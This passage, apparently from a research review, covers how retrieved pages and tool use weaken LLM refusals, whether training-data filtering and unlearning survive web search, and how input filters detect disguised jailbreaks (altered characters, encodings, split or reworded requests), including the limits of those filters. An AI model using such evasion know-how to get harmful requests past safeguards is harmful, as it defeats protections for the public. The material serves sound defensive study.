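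An answer counted as harmful if at least two of three safety classifiers flagged it. All five models gave harmful answers most often when they had an article containing the answer. With on-topic articles, the rate of harmful answers stayed near the baseline or fell below it for Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-8B. It rose slightly from a low baseline for Phi-4-14B and clearly increased only for Qwen2.5-7B. Random articles gave the safest results.

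The researchers also checked whether each answer contained the specific harmful information the question asked for. The table gives the percentage that did. This percentage measures how accurate the answers were, not whether the classifiers judged them harmful.

| Model | No documents | Article with the answer | On-topic articles | Random articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
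| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

The biggest increases in harmful answers were mostly on technical subjects such as explosives, drugs and cyberattacks. A model is more likely to lack the details on these subjects, so a page that contains the answer matters a great deal. On-topic articles barely changed how often Qwen gave the specific answer, so its additional harmful responses probably contained other harmful material on the subject.

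The low rates with random articles are less reassuring than they seem. The models were told to answer only from the documents, and in many responses they declined because the documents didn't contain the information. A model that declines for this reason may well answer once it has a page that contains it.

The two studies agree more than their main findings suggest. In both, pages that provided the answer raised harm the most, and unrelated pages left it near or below the baseline. The studies also agree on the three models that both tested. In AgentREVEAL, opposing pages raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 0.93 points, but raised Llama-3.1-8B's by only 0.17 and lowered Gemma-3-12B's by 0.05. Four of the eight AgentREVEAL models are versions of Qwen2.5, and opposing pages raised their scores by an average of 0.70 points, compared with 0.20 for the other four. Much of the disagreement therefore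 comes from the choice of models.

The RAG-Safety-Bench and AgentREVEAL results still differ somewhat. The on-topic articles in RAG-Safety-Bench are most like the AgentREVEAL pages that discuss a subject without giving the answer, and those pages raised the scores of both Gemma and Llama by about 0.4 points. The instruction to use only the documents could be one reason for the difference, but An and colleagues saw almost the same rates of unsafe answers with and without it.

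The types of request are a more likely reason. HarmBench includes writing tasks, such as producing misinformation, that a model can complete without any facts from the page. RAG-Safety-Bench excludes these tasks and asks for specific facts, so a model without the right article often can't supply them. The studies also score responses differently. AgentREVEAL uses a five-point scale, which registers partial compliance that yes-or-no classifiers can miss. The three classifiers in RAG-Safety-Bench agreed only moderately to substantially, with kappas from 0.47 to 0.66. Running each study's requests under the other's conditions would help settle the question.

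### Commitment to answering

AgentREVEAL's average was 2.66 when models fetched the page in response to the harmful request and 2.44 when they fetched it beforehand. Nawal and colleagues attribute the difference to commitment bias, meaning that a model which has already acted on a harmful request becomes less likely to refuse it. Seven of the eight models showed this difference. Among the Qwen models, it shrank from 0.41 points for the smallest to 0.21 for the largest.

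Splitting the task over two turns also gives the model another chance to refuse, which could explain the result even if commitment plays no part. The researchers checked this on six models, using the most helpful pages. Fetching the page in an earlier turn lowered the average score by 0.29 points. Adding a harmless exchange first, but keeping the fetch and the harmful request together, lowered it by only 0.10. Putting one harmless question between an early fetch and the harmful request lowered the score by a further 0.11, and a second question had almost no effect. Separating the fetch from the request therefore seems to matter more than the number of turns.

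Separation removes the extra harm from using the tool, but not the harm from having a relevant page. With separation, the average is 2.44, almost the same as the 2.47 for pasted text. Separation also raised accuracy on harmless trivia questions from 68.5 to 85.0 percent. But it works only when the system knows in advance which page to fetch, and a chatbot that has to write its own search query must read the request first.

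Takehi and colleagues provide further evidence that using a tool can weaken refusals whatever the tool returns. They tested eleven models on harmful requests that came with images. With tools, the models could zoom in, read text, label objects or run code. Every model failed to refuse a larger share of requests when it had tools, by 5.7 percentage points on average. That share rose from 14.6 to 16.8 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 20.8 to 25.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. It was nearly the same with a fake zoom tool that returned the original image (34.2 percent) as with a real one (34.0 percent).

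Failures also became more common with each additional tool call, even though the researchers counted only requests that the model had refused without tools. They think the model loses track of the harmful request among the tool outputs. Giving the model the request and image again just before its final answer reduced failures by 7.6 percent. This fits their explanation, but it also fits commitment bias, since repeating the request may lead the model to judge it again. The link with the number of calls is weaker evidence, because a model that is going to refuse is less likely to keep using tools.

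Another possibility is that refusals weaken before the model makes any call. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, gave eight open models harmful tasks, first without tools and then with tools available but with an instruction to reply in ordinary text. Refusals fell for every model, by 6 to 39 percentage points. The models had made no earlier call, so commitment to one can't explain the drop.

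How much of this applies to web search is unclear, because the tools included functions for carrying out the harmful tasks, which a search engine doesn't offer. The scoring also changed between conditions, from a classifier that judged text to a check for particular tool calls. In AgentREVEAL, the models also had a tool in the off-topic test, and their average score stayed below the baseline. Having a tool that fetches web pages therefore doesn't seem to be enough to cause harm.

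### Adding the effects together

Nawal and colleagues summarise their results with a formula for how much a relevant page increases the harm score:

increase in harm = relevance + commitment + stance effect × (stance − 1) ÷ 4

The relevance term is the increase from having any relevant page, even one that opposes the request. The commitment term applies only if the model fetches the page in the same turn as the harmful request. The last term grows with the page's stance, from zero for an opposing page to the full stance effect for a page that provides everything requested.

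The averages give 2.66 − 2.44 = 0.22 for commitment and 2.91 − 2.25 = 0.66 for the stance effect. Relevance should be about 0.23, which is the 0.45-point increase from opposing pages minus the 0.22 for commitment. This assumes that commitment has the same effect with opposing pages as with other pages. For a model that fetches a page with the complete answer, the formula gives:

1.80 + 0.23 + 0.22 + 0.66 = 2.91

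This necessarily equals the measured average, because the terms come from the same averages. A page that discusses the subject without providing the answer is a fairer test. Such a page has a stance of 2, for which the formula predicts 2.42, and the measured average was 2.73. In the formula, harm rises evenly with stance, but most of the measured increase comes between pages that oppose the request and pages that merely discuss it. The formula is useful for comparing the sizes of the effects, but not for predicting the harm from a given page.

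### Long inputs

Length is the easiest explanation to test, because researchers can add text unrelated to the request. AgentREVEAL and RAG-Safety-Bench both found that unrelated pages didn't make the models more harmful, which counts against this explanation. The random articles in RAG-Safety-Bench may have been shorter than the on-topic ones, since they total about 8,300 characters in the paper's sample record, compared with 33,900 for the on-topic articles. But in AgentREVEAL's refusal-word test, the off-topic page was as long as the opposing page and had a much smaller effect. Shortening the AgentREVEAL pages to 400-word summaries also removed only about a third of the increase in harm.

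An and colleagues found more unsafe answers as they added documents. But those documents were all relevant to the question, so the model received more on-topic material as well as more text.

Very long inputs can raise or lower refusal rates. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added up to 200,000 tokens of padding to harmful agent tasks. With random tokens after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5 to 40 percent. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80 percent to about 10 percent according to the paper's abstract, or to about half its starting level according to the results section. GPT-5 kept refusing at a high rate. Both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast also became much worse at harmless tasks, so some of the change in refusals may reflect a general decline in performance. These inputs were also far longer than the roughly 6,000 tokens in Anthropic's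 Shannon example.

### Smaller effects in closed models

Most of these experiments used small open models. Nawal and colleagues also tested six models that they class as closed, although one of them, DeepSeek-V3, has downloadable weights. The middle column shows how much an opposing page raised the mean harm score compared with no page, excluding copyright requests. The last column shows how much higher the score was when the model fetched an opposing page in response to the harmful request rather than beforehand.

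| Model | Effect of an opposing page | Effect of fetching on the harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | +0.22 | −0.37 |
| o4-mini | +0.07 | +0.04 |
| GPT-4 | +0.09 | +0.07 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +0.39 | +0.08 |
| Claude Sonnet (3.5 for the page, 3.7 for the fetch) | +0.07 | +0.26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.61 | +0.31 |

GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused nearly every request when given no page, and adding an opposing page barely changed that. The increases for the two Gemini models were closer to the open models' average of 0.45.

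The paper leaves out copyright requests because the opposing pages for them usually discuss enforcement rather than the work the user wants. This concern is reasonable, but leaving them out affects the result. On copyright requests, opposing pages lowered the harm score by 1.75 to 3.38 points for four of the six models. Copyright makes up a quarter of the full set of 320 requests, so including it at that proportion would turn the average effect negative for at least three models.

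Closed models also fetch pages less often when they have a choice. Given a harmful request and an optional tool, o4-mini fetched a page 1.4 percent of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 26.7 percent, while the Qwen models ranged from 33.8 to 85.1 percent. The average effect should therefore be smaller in ordinary use than in tests where the model is told to fetch a page.

Fetching the page beforehand reduced the attack success rate against Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 11.7 to 4.3 percent and against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 17.1 to 8.5 percent, but raised it against DeepSeek-V3 from 23.1 to 32.7 percent. The paper doesn't explain why DeepSeek-V3 differed, so a developer who wants to separate fetching from answering should test the change on their own model first.

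## Knowledge removed from training that search can supply

Developers filter dangerous material out of training data mainly because a jailbreak that gets past a model's refusals still can't extract facts the model never learned. After training, they can try unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge.

Both measures matter most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Users can train these models to stop refusing, and the developer can't filter the output or monitor who uses them. Researchers disagree about how much the measures still help once a model can search.

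### Training on filtered data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested filtering by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. One model trained on unfiltered data and the others on filtered versions of the same data. All other settings were the same, so differences in what the models knew should come from the filter.

The filter first checks each document against a list of about 6,000 technical terms drawn from papers on biological threats. Documents with two or more of these terms go to a classifier, which decides whether to remove them. A stronger version skips the classifier and removes every such document, which amounts to 8 to 9 percent of the data. The paper's "weak" version applies the strong rule to the first 500 billion tokens and uses the classifier only for the last 50 billion. Even with the classifier running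 throughout, filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation needed for training.

The researchers measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice biology questions. The facts it tests stand in for weapons knowledge and aren't dangerous in themselves. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46 percent of the original questions right, so the researchers dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. In a second test, with 1,076 questions, they never showed the model the options together, and counted the option it gave the highest probability as its answer. Guessing would score about 25 percent on either test.

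| Training data | Multiple choice (%) | Options scored separately (%) | General knowledge, MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 |

Filtering lowered the models' scores to near chance on the second test and barely affected their general knowledge. But on multiple choice, the filtered models still beat chance by at least half as much as the unfiltered model did. Some of that margin may come from skill at choosing between options rather than knowledge of biology.

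The researchers then trained the models further on papers about the removed subjects. After 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, the filtered models had improved but still scored below the unfiltered one. Earlier safeguards, added after the main training, had usually failed within a few hundred steps. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also actively suppressed medical knowledge while training a model on filtered data. Their model with 1 billion parameters needed more than 20 times as much further training as a model trained with filtering alone to match an unfiltered model on medical text.

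These were small models, and a more capable one may be able to infer missing facts from the rest of its training. The clearest figures from a large model are for hacking rather than biology. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model in the 3-trillion-parameter class. The model scored 81.0 percent on Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without the safety measures, but it still did better than its predecessor. Moonshot kept the model's general coding skills, which probably account for much of its remaining hacking ability.

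Filtering also seems better at removing facts than at preventing behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues point to earlier studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to jailbreak than models trained with it. They suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small set of documents, while a model can learn a tendency to write abuse from almost any text. If so, filtering would do little to stop a model from complying with requests that need no special knowledge, such as writing misinformation.

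### When the answer is on the page

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtered models could use dangerous knowledge supplied to them. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The models answered each question twice, once from memory and once with the abstract in the context.

*Deep Ignorance*, a summary by EleutherAI, which led the project, reports that the filtered model scored close to chance from memory. When given the abstract, it scored only slightly below the unfiltered model. This fits the results of RAG-Safety-Bench, where ordinary models gave the specific harmful answer far more often when they had the article containing it.

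The test was easy for the models because every abstract contained the answer, and the researchers asked for questions that a non-expert could trivially answer from it. A real search can return irrelevant or contradictory pages, and a real project may need facts from dozens of them. The result shows that filtered models can read and repeat a dangerous fact, but it doesn't show that they can do much with it.

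The researchers also tried a defence called circuit breaking, which trains the model so that text on a forbidden subject disrupts its internal processing while other text is processed as before. This interferes with using the knowledge as well as recalling it, so it also works on text in the model's context. Filtered models with circuit breaking were less likely to answer correctly even when they had the abstract. However, further training on harmless text was enough to undo circuit breaking when it was used alone. None of the defences in the study withstood a combination of attacks.

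### Unlearned facts and search tools

In *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) used four unlearning methods to remove facts about public figures from Qwen-3-4B, then gave the resulting models tools such as web search. Gradient ascent makes the model worse at predicting the unwanted text, refusal tuning teaches it to decline, and DPO and NPO train it to avoid the unwanted answers. The scores below are roughly the percentage of the correct answer's words that the model reproduced, so lower scores mean better forgetting. The last two columns cover only adversarial questions, which use attack techniques to draw out the facts.

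| Model | No tools | With tools | With tools, after extra training | Adversarial, with tools | Adversarial, with tools, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.7 | 74.6 | – | 74.1 | – |
| Gradient ascent | 45.8 | 61.1 | 51.6 | 74.2 | 66.2 |
| DPO | 51.1 | 67.1 | 53.9 | 65.5 | 56.9 |
| Refusal tuning | 42.9 | 67.5 | 52.2 | 70.1 | 67.2 |
| NPO | 44.6 | 68.6 | 47.5 | 69.9 | 52.7 |

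Every unlearned model revealed more with tools than the original model did without them. Unlearning still had some effect, since the unlearned models scored 6 to 13.5 points below the original when all had tools. In a separate test on copyrighted books, NPO lowered the score from 37.9 to 9.7, and tools raised it to 29.8.

Chen and colleagues propose the extra training in the table as a remedy. The model practises with simulated tools and gains a point for refusing a question about a forgotten subject or giving an uninformative answer. It loses two points for revealing the answer, and half a point for risky searching even if it doesn't reveal the answer. On other questions, it gains points for correct answers and loses them for needless refusals. After this training, the NPO model with tools scored 47.5, close to its score without tools. Its score on related facts it was supposed to keep fell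 from 60.6 to 55.8.

This remedy is largely refusal training, because it teaches the model not to look for or repeat something it could easily find. Like other refusal training, it can fail on adversarial questions. For the model with refusal tuning, the extra training lowered the score on fill-in-the-blank questions from 73.2 to 15.3, but the score on adversarial questions only from 70.1 to 67.2. The NPO model improved more on adversarial questions but still reproduced about half of the correct wording.

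Facts about public figures are easy to find online, so these results probably overstate how much knowledge of an obscure technical subject a search would restore. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more controlled test with fictional authors, a memory store and a set of searchable pages. But the pages in the experiments contained nothing about the forgotten authors, so the results can't show how much of the removed knowledge a search would restore.

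Lin and colleagues found that unlearned models made up answers instead of refusing. *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) reports the same behaviour with hazardous biology questions. After unlearning with RMU, a common method, Qwen2.5-14B refused 0.4 percent of the questions and answered 91.2 percent incorrectly. Wrong answers weren't always harmless. At least one of three judge models flagged details usable for harm in 13.8 percent of all the model's answers.

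Lee and colleagues think developers should keep hazardous knowledge in the model and train it to control when it uses that knowledge. Their method puts a special marker before hazardous sentences in the training text. The model learns to answer hazardous questions when the marker is present and to refuse them otherwise, and the public service never adds the marker. The model refused 87.9 percent of the hazardous questions, and 6.9 percent of its answers contained usable details. Across 24 training runs, models that retained more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing hazardous questions without refusing harmless ones (a rank correlation of 0.54).

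This is a problem for filtering if it also holds for models with search. A model that knows little about a subject may not recognise a question as dangerous, and a web page could turn its harmless wrong answer into a correct one. Lee and colleagues didn't test search, so this is a guess. Their method suits only models that stay on the developer's servers, since the hazardous knowledge remains in the weights.

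### Does filtering still matter?

Critics argue that search makes filtering training data redundant. A model with search can read what the developers removed, so the developers need another safeguard to stop the model from using it. Any safeguard that can do this should also stop the model from using what it learned in training.

The argument works only if safeguards added after training are reliable. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), a paper on filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents, calls filtering the safer option because those safeguards are still weak. A jailbreak also has to achieve more against a filtered model, which must send a query and fetch a page instead of writing the answer directly. The developer can check both the query and the page. This advantage disappears with an open-weight model, because the user runs the search tool and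 can leave out the checks.

Defenders of filtering also argue that a model can read a page and still lack expertise. The small gap between filtered and unfiltered models on the open-book questions fits this view. EleutherAI suggests that the best answers may draw on both the page and what the model already knows. But questions that non-experts can answer from an abstract are a poor test of expertise, so the gap could be larger on harder tasks.

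*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing this. OpenAI researchers trained the company's open-weight model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology tasks, with web browsing available. It still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the company's "High" risk level for biology. OpenAI had reportedly filtered gpt-oss's training data, but without an unfiltered copy for comparison, it is unclear whether filtering was why it did worse. The models are also more than a year old.

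*Deep Ignorance* says in a footnote that a model with search probably gives an attacker little extra help, because the attacker could use the search engine directly. Its lead author withdrew that claim in a post this fall, after getting a great deal of help from AI agents on experiments he already knew how to code (O'Brien, 2026). O'Brien also writes that the paper's picture of filtering may be "too rosy" and argues that open-weight developers need ways to stop models from reasoning about dangerous material in their context.

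O'Brien's experience weakens the argument from expertise. A person may lack the skill to use a page they find, but a strong model may supply that skill from its general training, which a narrow filter leaves intact. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score of 81.0 percent suggests that models can do this in hacking. Biology may be different, because much of it depends on specific facts and laboratory experience.

The critics are mostly right about single facts that a search can find, because both filtered and unlearned models repeated such facts readily. They haven't shown that filtering is useless for longer projects. A fair test would give filtered and unfiltered versions of a strong model the same search engine and a task that requires combining many sources.

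A filtered model's ability to use supplied knowledge could be an advantage when the model runs on its developer's own servers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train one filtered model and give it access to a database of the removed material only when it works for trusted users.

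## Detecting disguised requests before the model answers

An input filter runs on every message, so it has to be fast and use little compute. But Shahriar and colleagues found that stronger defences for agents consistently take more time and tokens. Developers therefore tend to use filters that are much simpler than the models they protect. Disguised requests rely on the model being able to interpret a message that the filter can't.

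### Why the model understands more than the filter

*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) describes a filter with 0.6 billion parameters that typically returns a result in 14 milliseconds. The paper compares it with 34 other open filters, the largest of which has 15 billion parameters, still far fewer than the models behind leading chatbots.

Training adds to the gap because a model learns to read many kinds of text in its general training, but its safety training covers fewer of them. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), a classification of jailbreaks, calls this "mismatched generalization" and suggests that a model becomes more vulnerable as requests get further from its safety training. Filters have the same problem if their developers train them mainly on plain English.

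*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for some models, a filter can't tell harmful prompts from innocent ones if it runs much faster than the model. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which take little computation to create but a lot to solve. The model has time to solve a puzzle that hides a harmful instruction, but the filter doesn't, so it can't distinguish the puzzle from an innocent message.

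The proof assumes that such puzzles exist, and the researchers acknowledge that the models in it are contrived. It doesn't show that every filter for an ordinary chatbot must fail. Still, Fairoze and colleagues started from a similar result and got past four commercial systems and fourteen open filters, according to *Unread or Unenforced?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026).

Disguises come in four broad kinds:

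- Altering characters changes the spelling or the underlying symbols but leaves the text readable.
- Encoding converts the message into another system of symbols or another language, which the model has to convert back.
- Splitting spreads the request over several parts or messages that look harmless separately.
- Rewording expresses the request in fluent sentences that hide its purpose.

### Word lists and character clean-up

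The simplest filter blocks any message that contains certain words or patterns. It catches undisguised requests but misses most disguised ones, because disguises change the words. It also flags harmless messages that use the same words. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) describes a scanner, based partly on word patterns, for AI agents that make payments. In a test on harmless text, its false alarms were split equally among policy pages in Hebrew, code that contained payment words, and tutorials with numbered steps.

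Trained classifiers can have a similar weakness. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that a filter's decision can depend on a message's keywords instead of its meaning. In their own tests, the open filter WildGuard blocked 45 of 100 harmless prompts on the same topics as a set of harmful ones.

Normalising characters makes other checks harder to evade. The software replaces look-alike letters with standard ones and deletes invisible characters before the other filters read the message, because a word list can't match a word with an invisible character in the middle. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026), a design for checking the text that an agent sends out, puts this step first for the same reason.

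Some of the deleted characters have legitimate uses, although that paper describes them as having none. Persian and several Indian scripts use invisible joining characters, and so do many emoji. Replacing look-alike letters can also garble a message that mixes Russian or Greek with English. A safer design would run the checks on a normalised copy and give the model the original.

Normalising doesn't help against rewording or splitting, and it can't decode a cipher. The payment scanner caught look-alike letters and invisible characters without any extra step, but it needed a separate decoder for encoded text.

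### Perplexity and other signs of odd text

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp[−(1/n) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)]

Here n is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability the model gave to a token, given the ones before it. Suppose a message has three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Their product is 0.01, so the perplexity is 0.01 to the power of −1/3, or about 4.6. On average, the model's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among 4.6 equally likely tokens. A high perplexity means the model gave the text's tokens low probabilities, and the filter flags any message whose perplexity is above a chosen threshold.

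Perplexity filters work well against automated attacks that add a string of gibberish to a request. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) cites a test in which nearly 90 percent of such strings had a perplexity above 1,000. In a long message, a short string may barely raise the average perplexity, so some filters score a few tokens at a time.

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested a perplexity filter on emails retrieved by Gemini models in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. The filter caught 75 percent of the gibberish attacks on Gemini 1.5 Flash with no false alarms on harmless emails. In another comparison, scoring 20 tokens at a time caught 81 percent, also without false alarms. The filter did poorly on attacks written in readable language. The researchers also warn that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity,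 so a threshold that suits emails could block a lot of programmers' text.

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) described perplexity filters used alone as "heavy-handed". These filters also led to more interest in attacks with low perplexity, according to the survey *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024).

Pratap and colleagues tested a perplexity filter on 100 jailbreak prompts from public sources, most of them written in fluent language. The filter flagged none of them at any of five thresholds. They report this as zero detections in 3,000 records, but these are the same 100 prompts counted once for each combination of six models and five thresholds.

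The paper's other comparisons need some caution. The attack success rate against Microsoft's Phi-4 was 24 percent without the perplexity filter and 11 percent with it. The filter flagged nothing, so the difference must have another cause, such as chance variation between runs. The paper also reports that SmoothLLM, a defence that randomly changes characters in copies of the prompt, raised Phi-4's rate to 38 percent. That 14-point rise is about as large as the 13-point drop with the perplexity filter, so it may not be an effect of the defence either.

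Hand-written jailbreaks aren't always fluent. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) gives perplexity results for eight sets of them on a Llama 2 model. It reports AUC, the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless prompt, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Perplexity had an AUC between 0.43 and 0.55 on three sets and above 0.93 on three others.

Another test for encoded text needs less computation. It measures the average number of characters per token. Tokenisers, the programs that divide text into tokens, have single tokens for common words but need several short ones for rare strings. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) gives an example of 613 characters of English, which GPT-4o's tokeniser divided into 128 tokens before encoding and 294 afterwards, so the average fell from 4.8 to 2.1 characters per token. For this tokeniser, the filter flags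 any text with an average below 2.92.

The tests used about 20,000 English prompts and five encoded versions of each. The method was more than 99 percent accurate with all four tokenisers, and it worked on text as short as about three tokens. But on an even mix of ordinary and encoded prompts, 99.6 percent accuracy could still mean false alarms on up to 0.8 percent of the ordinary ones. The thresholds also seem to come from the same prompts as the test, which would slightly inflate the results.

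Ordinary Chinese and Arabic text also has few characters per token, so Zychlinski and Kainan use a second tokeniser to recognise it and prevent the filter from mistaking it for encoded English. The filter could still mistake programmers' access keys and compressed code for encoded text, since these tend to break into short tokens too. The number of characters per token also doesn't show whether an encoded message is harmful.

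Odd text is easier to detect than a fluent rewording because its form is unusual. Software can measure that without interpreting the message, and relatively few innocent messages look similar. A fluent rewording has the same form as an ordinary question, so detecting it requires judging its purpose, which may depend on facts that aren't in the message, such as who is asking.

### Decoding the message before classifying it

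A filter can also decode a message before checking it. *DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses a decoder for one common encoding, one less widely supported language and one simple cipher. The decoded text goes to Llama Guard, Meta's open safety classifier, which the researchers trained further on jailbreaks.

DecipherGuard caught 94 percent of 18,790 jailbreak prompts, which were made by applying ten attack methods to 1,879 harmful requests. The best existing filter caught 58 percent. Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation filter caught 24 to 37 percentage points fewer of the requests when they were disguised than when they were not. DecipherGuard's extra training mattered more than its decoder, since removing the training lowered its catch rate by 34.7 points and removing the decoder lowered it by 18.6.

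The paper combines the catch rate and the false-alarm rate into a single score of 96.4 percent. If that score is the geometric mean of the share of attacks caught and the share of safe requests let through, about 1.1 percent of the safe requests were wrongly flagged. The safe requests were 2,000 ordinary instructions from a public dataset, so the false-alarm rate could be higher for people who paste code or mix languages.

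Decoding translates an unusual language instead of treating it as a sign of bad intent, which is fairer to the people who speak it. But a decoder can only reverse disguises that its developers anticipated, and it doesn't help with fluent rewording.

It also helps only if the filter failed because it couldn't read the message. Zhang and colleagues point out that a filter might recognise harmful content and still let it through, in which case the filter needs better training instead. To tell the two failures apart, they trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard as these filters read plain prompts. They then used it to look for the same signs of harm in the filters' activity on disguised prompts.

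Neither filter blocked more than 2 of 100 harmful prompts under any true cipher. The researchers couldn't tell whether the filters had failed to recognise the harmful content in these ciphers or had recognised it and let it through. An early result suggested that Llama Guard had recognised 77 of 100 prompts in one cipher and allowed them all, but this was probably an artefact, because the model that Llama Guard is built on couldn't decode that cipher. After stricter checks, the researchers had clear evidence of harmful content being recognised but allowed for only one kind of altered characters, in 7 or 8 of 100 prompts.

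### Classifiers trained on disguised examples

Developers can train a classifier on disguised requests. Oblakov and colleagues trained HiveTraceGuard-Pro on 464,092 examples in Russian and English, including 38,729 with altered or encoded text. They disguised harmless examples as well as harmful ones, so that the classifier wouldn't learn to treat a disguise as proof of harm.

The table shows how well this worked on 450 harmless and 345 harmful requests in Russian, written in different ways. Innocent people also write in all of these ways, for example by forgetting to switch their keyboard from English to Russian.

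| How the request was written | Harmless requests flagged (%) | Harmful requests missed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Normally | 5.3 | 4.1 |
| In capitals | 17.3 | 7.0 |
| In Latin letters | 13.1 | 8.1 |
| With the wrong keyboard layout | 26.2 | 12.5 |
| Reworded informally | 10.7 | 30.7 |

Capitals more than tripled the false alarms, although they don't change the meaning. Converting each message to lower case first would probably fix this, since the filter flagged only 3.3 percent of harmless requests in lower case. Informal rewording, which wasn't in the training data, led to by far the most misses. This fits the idea that a change of wording is harder to detect than a change of form.

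Training the filter on a disguise helps it catch that disguise. An earlier version missed 67.5 percent of harmful requests typed with the wrong keyboard layout, partly because its training examples used a slightly different conversion from the test. The released version missed 12.5 percent but flagged about a quarter of the harmless requests. Over six rounds of new training data and one change of training method, the shares of disguised attacks and disguised harmless messages that the filter flagged repeatedly rose or fell together.

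The developers wrote this test and used it while building the filter, so the results may somewhat overstate its accuracy. The filter missed 14 of 156 attacks in a separate set held back until the end. In their wider comparison of 35 filters, the median filter flagged 22.7 percent of harmless examples and missed 22.2 percent of harmful ones. Many of the harmless examples came from sets designed to look suspicious, so false alarms should be rarer in ordinary use.

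Filters differ widely in how often they catch the same disguise. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested several filters against ten jailbreak methods. When one method hid requests to Llama 3.1 in program code, OpenAI's moderation filter caught 5 percent of the inputs, while Meta's Llama Guard caught 56 percent and its PromptGuard caught all of them. Xin and colleagues conclude that nearly every method they tried can be detected by at least one filter, but a developer who ran all the filters would also get all their false alarms.

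Another approach compares the meaning of a message with a stored collection of known jailbreaks. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (2026) reports that a collection in English also worked for other languages. It caught 78 to 92 percent of attacks based on familiar templates, while wrongly flagging at most 1 percent of harmless messages. A larger collection caught more attacks but wrongly flagged more harmless messages, and the paper concludes that similarity alone isn't enough.

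Splitting a request across several messages is a problem for any filter that reads one message at a time. Pratap and colleagues tried a monitor that rechecked the whole conversation after each of four messages. The split requests still succeeded in 42 percent of conversations, and the monitor raised an alarm in only 12 percent of the successful ones. Four of the six models had refused every jailbreak sent as a single message, but splitting worked against all six at least some of the time.

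### Why most flags are false alarms

A false-alarm rate of 1 percent sounds low, but attacks are probably rare among the messages a chatbot receives. As an illustration, with invented numbers, take a million requests of which 100 are attacks. The detector catches 90 percent of the attacks and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless requests:

- attacks caught: 100 × 90% = 90
- false alarms: 999,900 × 1% = 9,999
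- share of flags that are correct: 90 ÷ (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

Only about one flag in 112 is correct. Even if the detector caught every attack, only 100 of its 10,099 flags would be correct, or about 1 percent. For half the flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless request in 11,000. None of the results above shows a false-alarm rate that low on a varied sample of ordinary messages.

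The false alarms also won't be spread evenly across users. Someone who pastes encoded data into a chatbot every day could set off the filter repeatedly, while most people never do. A single flag is therefore poor grounds for banning an account, and is more useful as a reason to run a slower, more careful check, as OpenAI does with GPT-6 Astra.

### Checking the search query

A filter should judge the user's request before the system adds any web pages to it. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) found that adding five retrieved documents changed input filters' verdicts in about 14 percent of cases. Harmless Wikipedia pages pushed the verdicts towards "safe", which reduced false alarms on harmless requests but could also cause filters to miss harmful ones.

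If the request gets past the filter, the model's search query offers a second chance to check what the user wants. Search engines work best with ordinary words, so a model that has understood a disguised request will probably search for its subject in plain language. Even a simple filter may be able to interpret that query.

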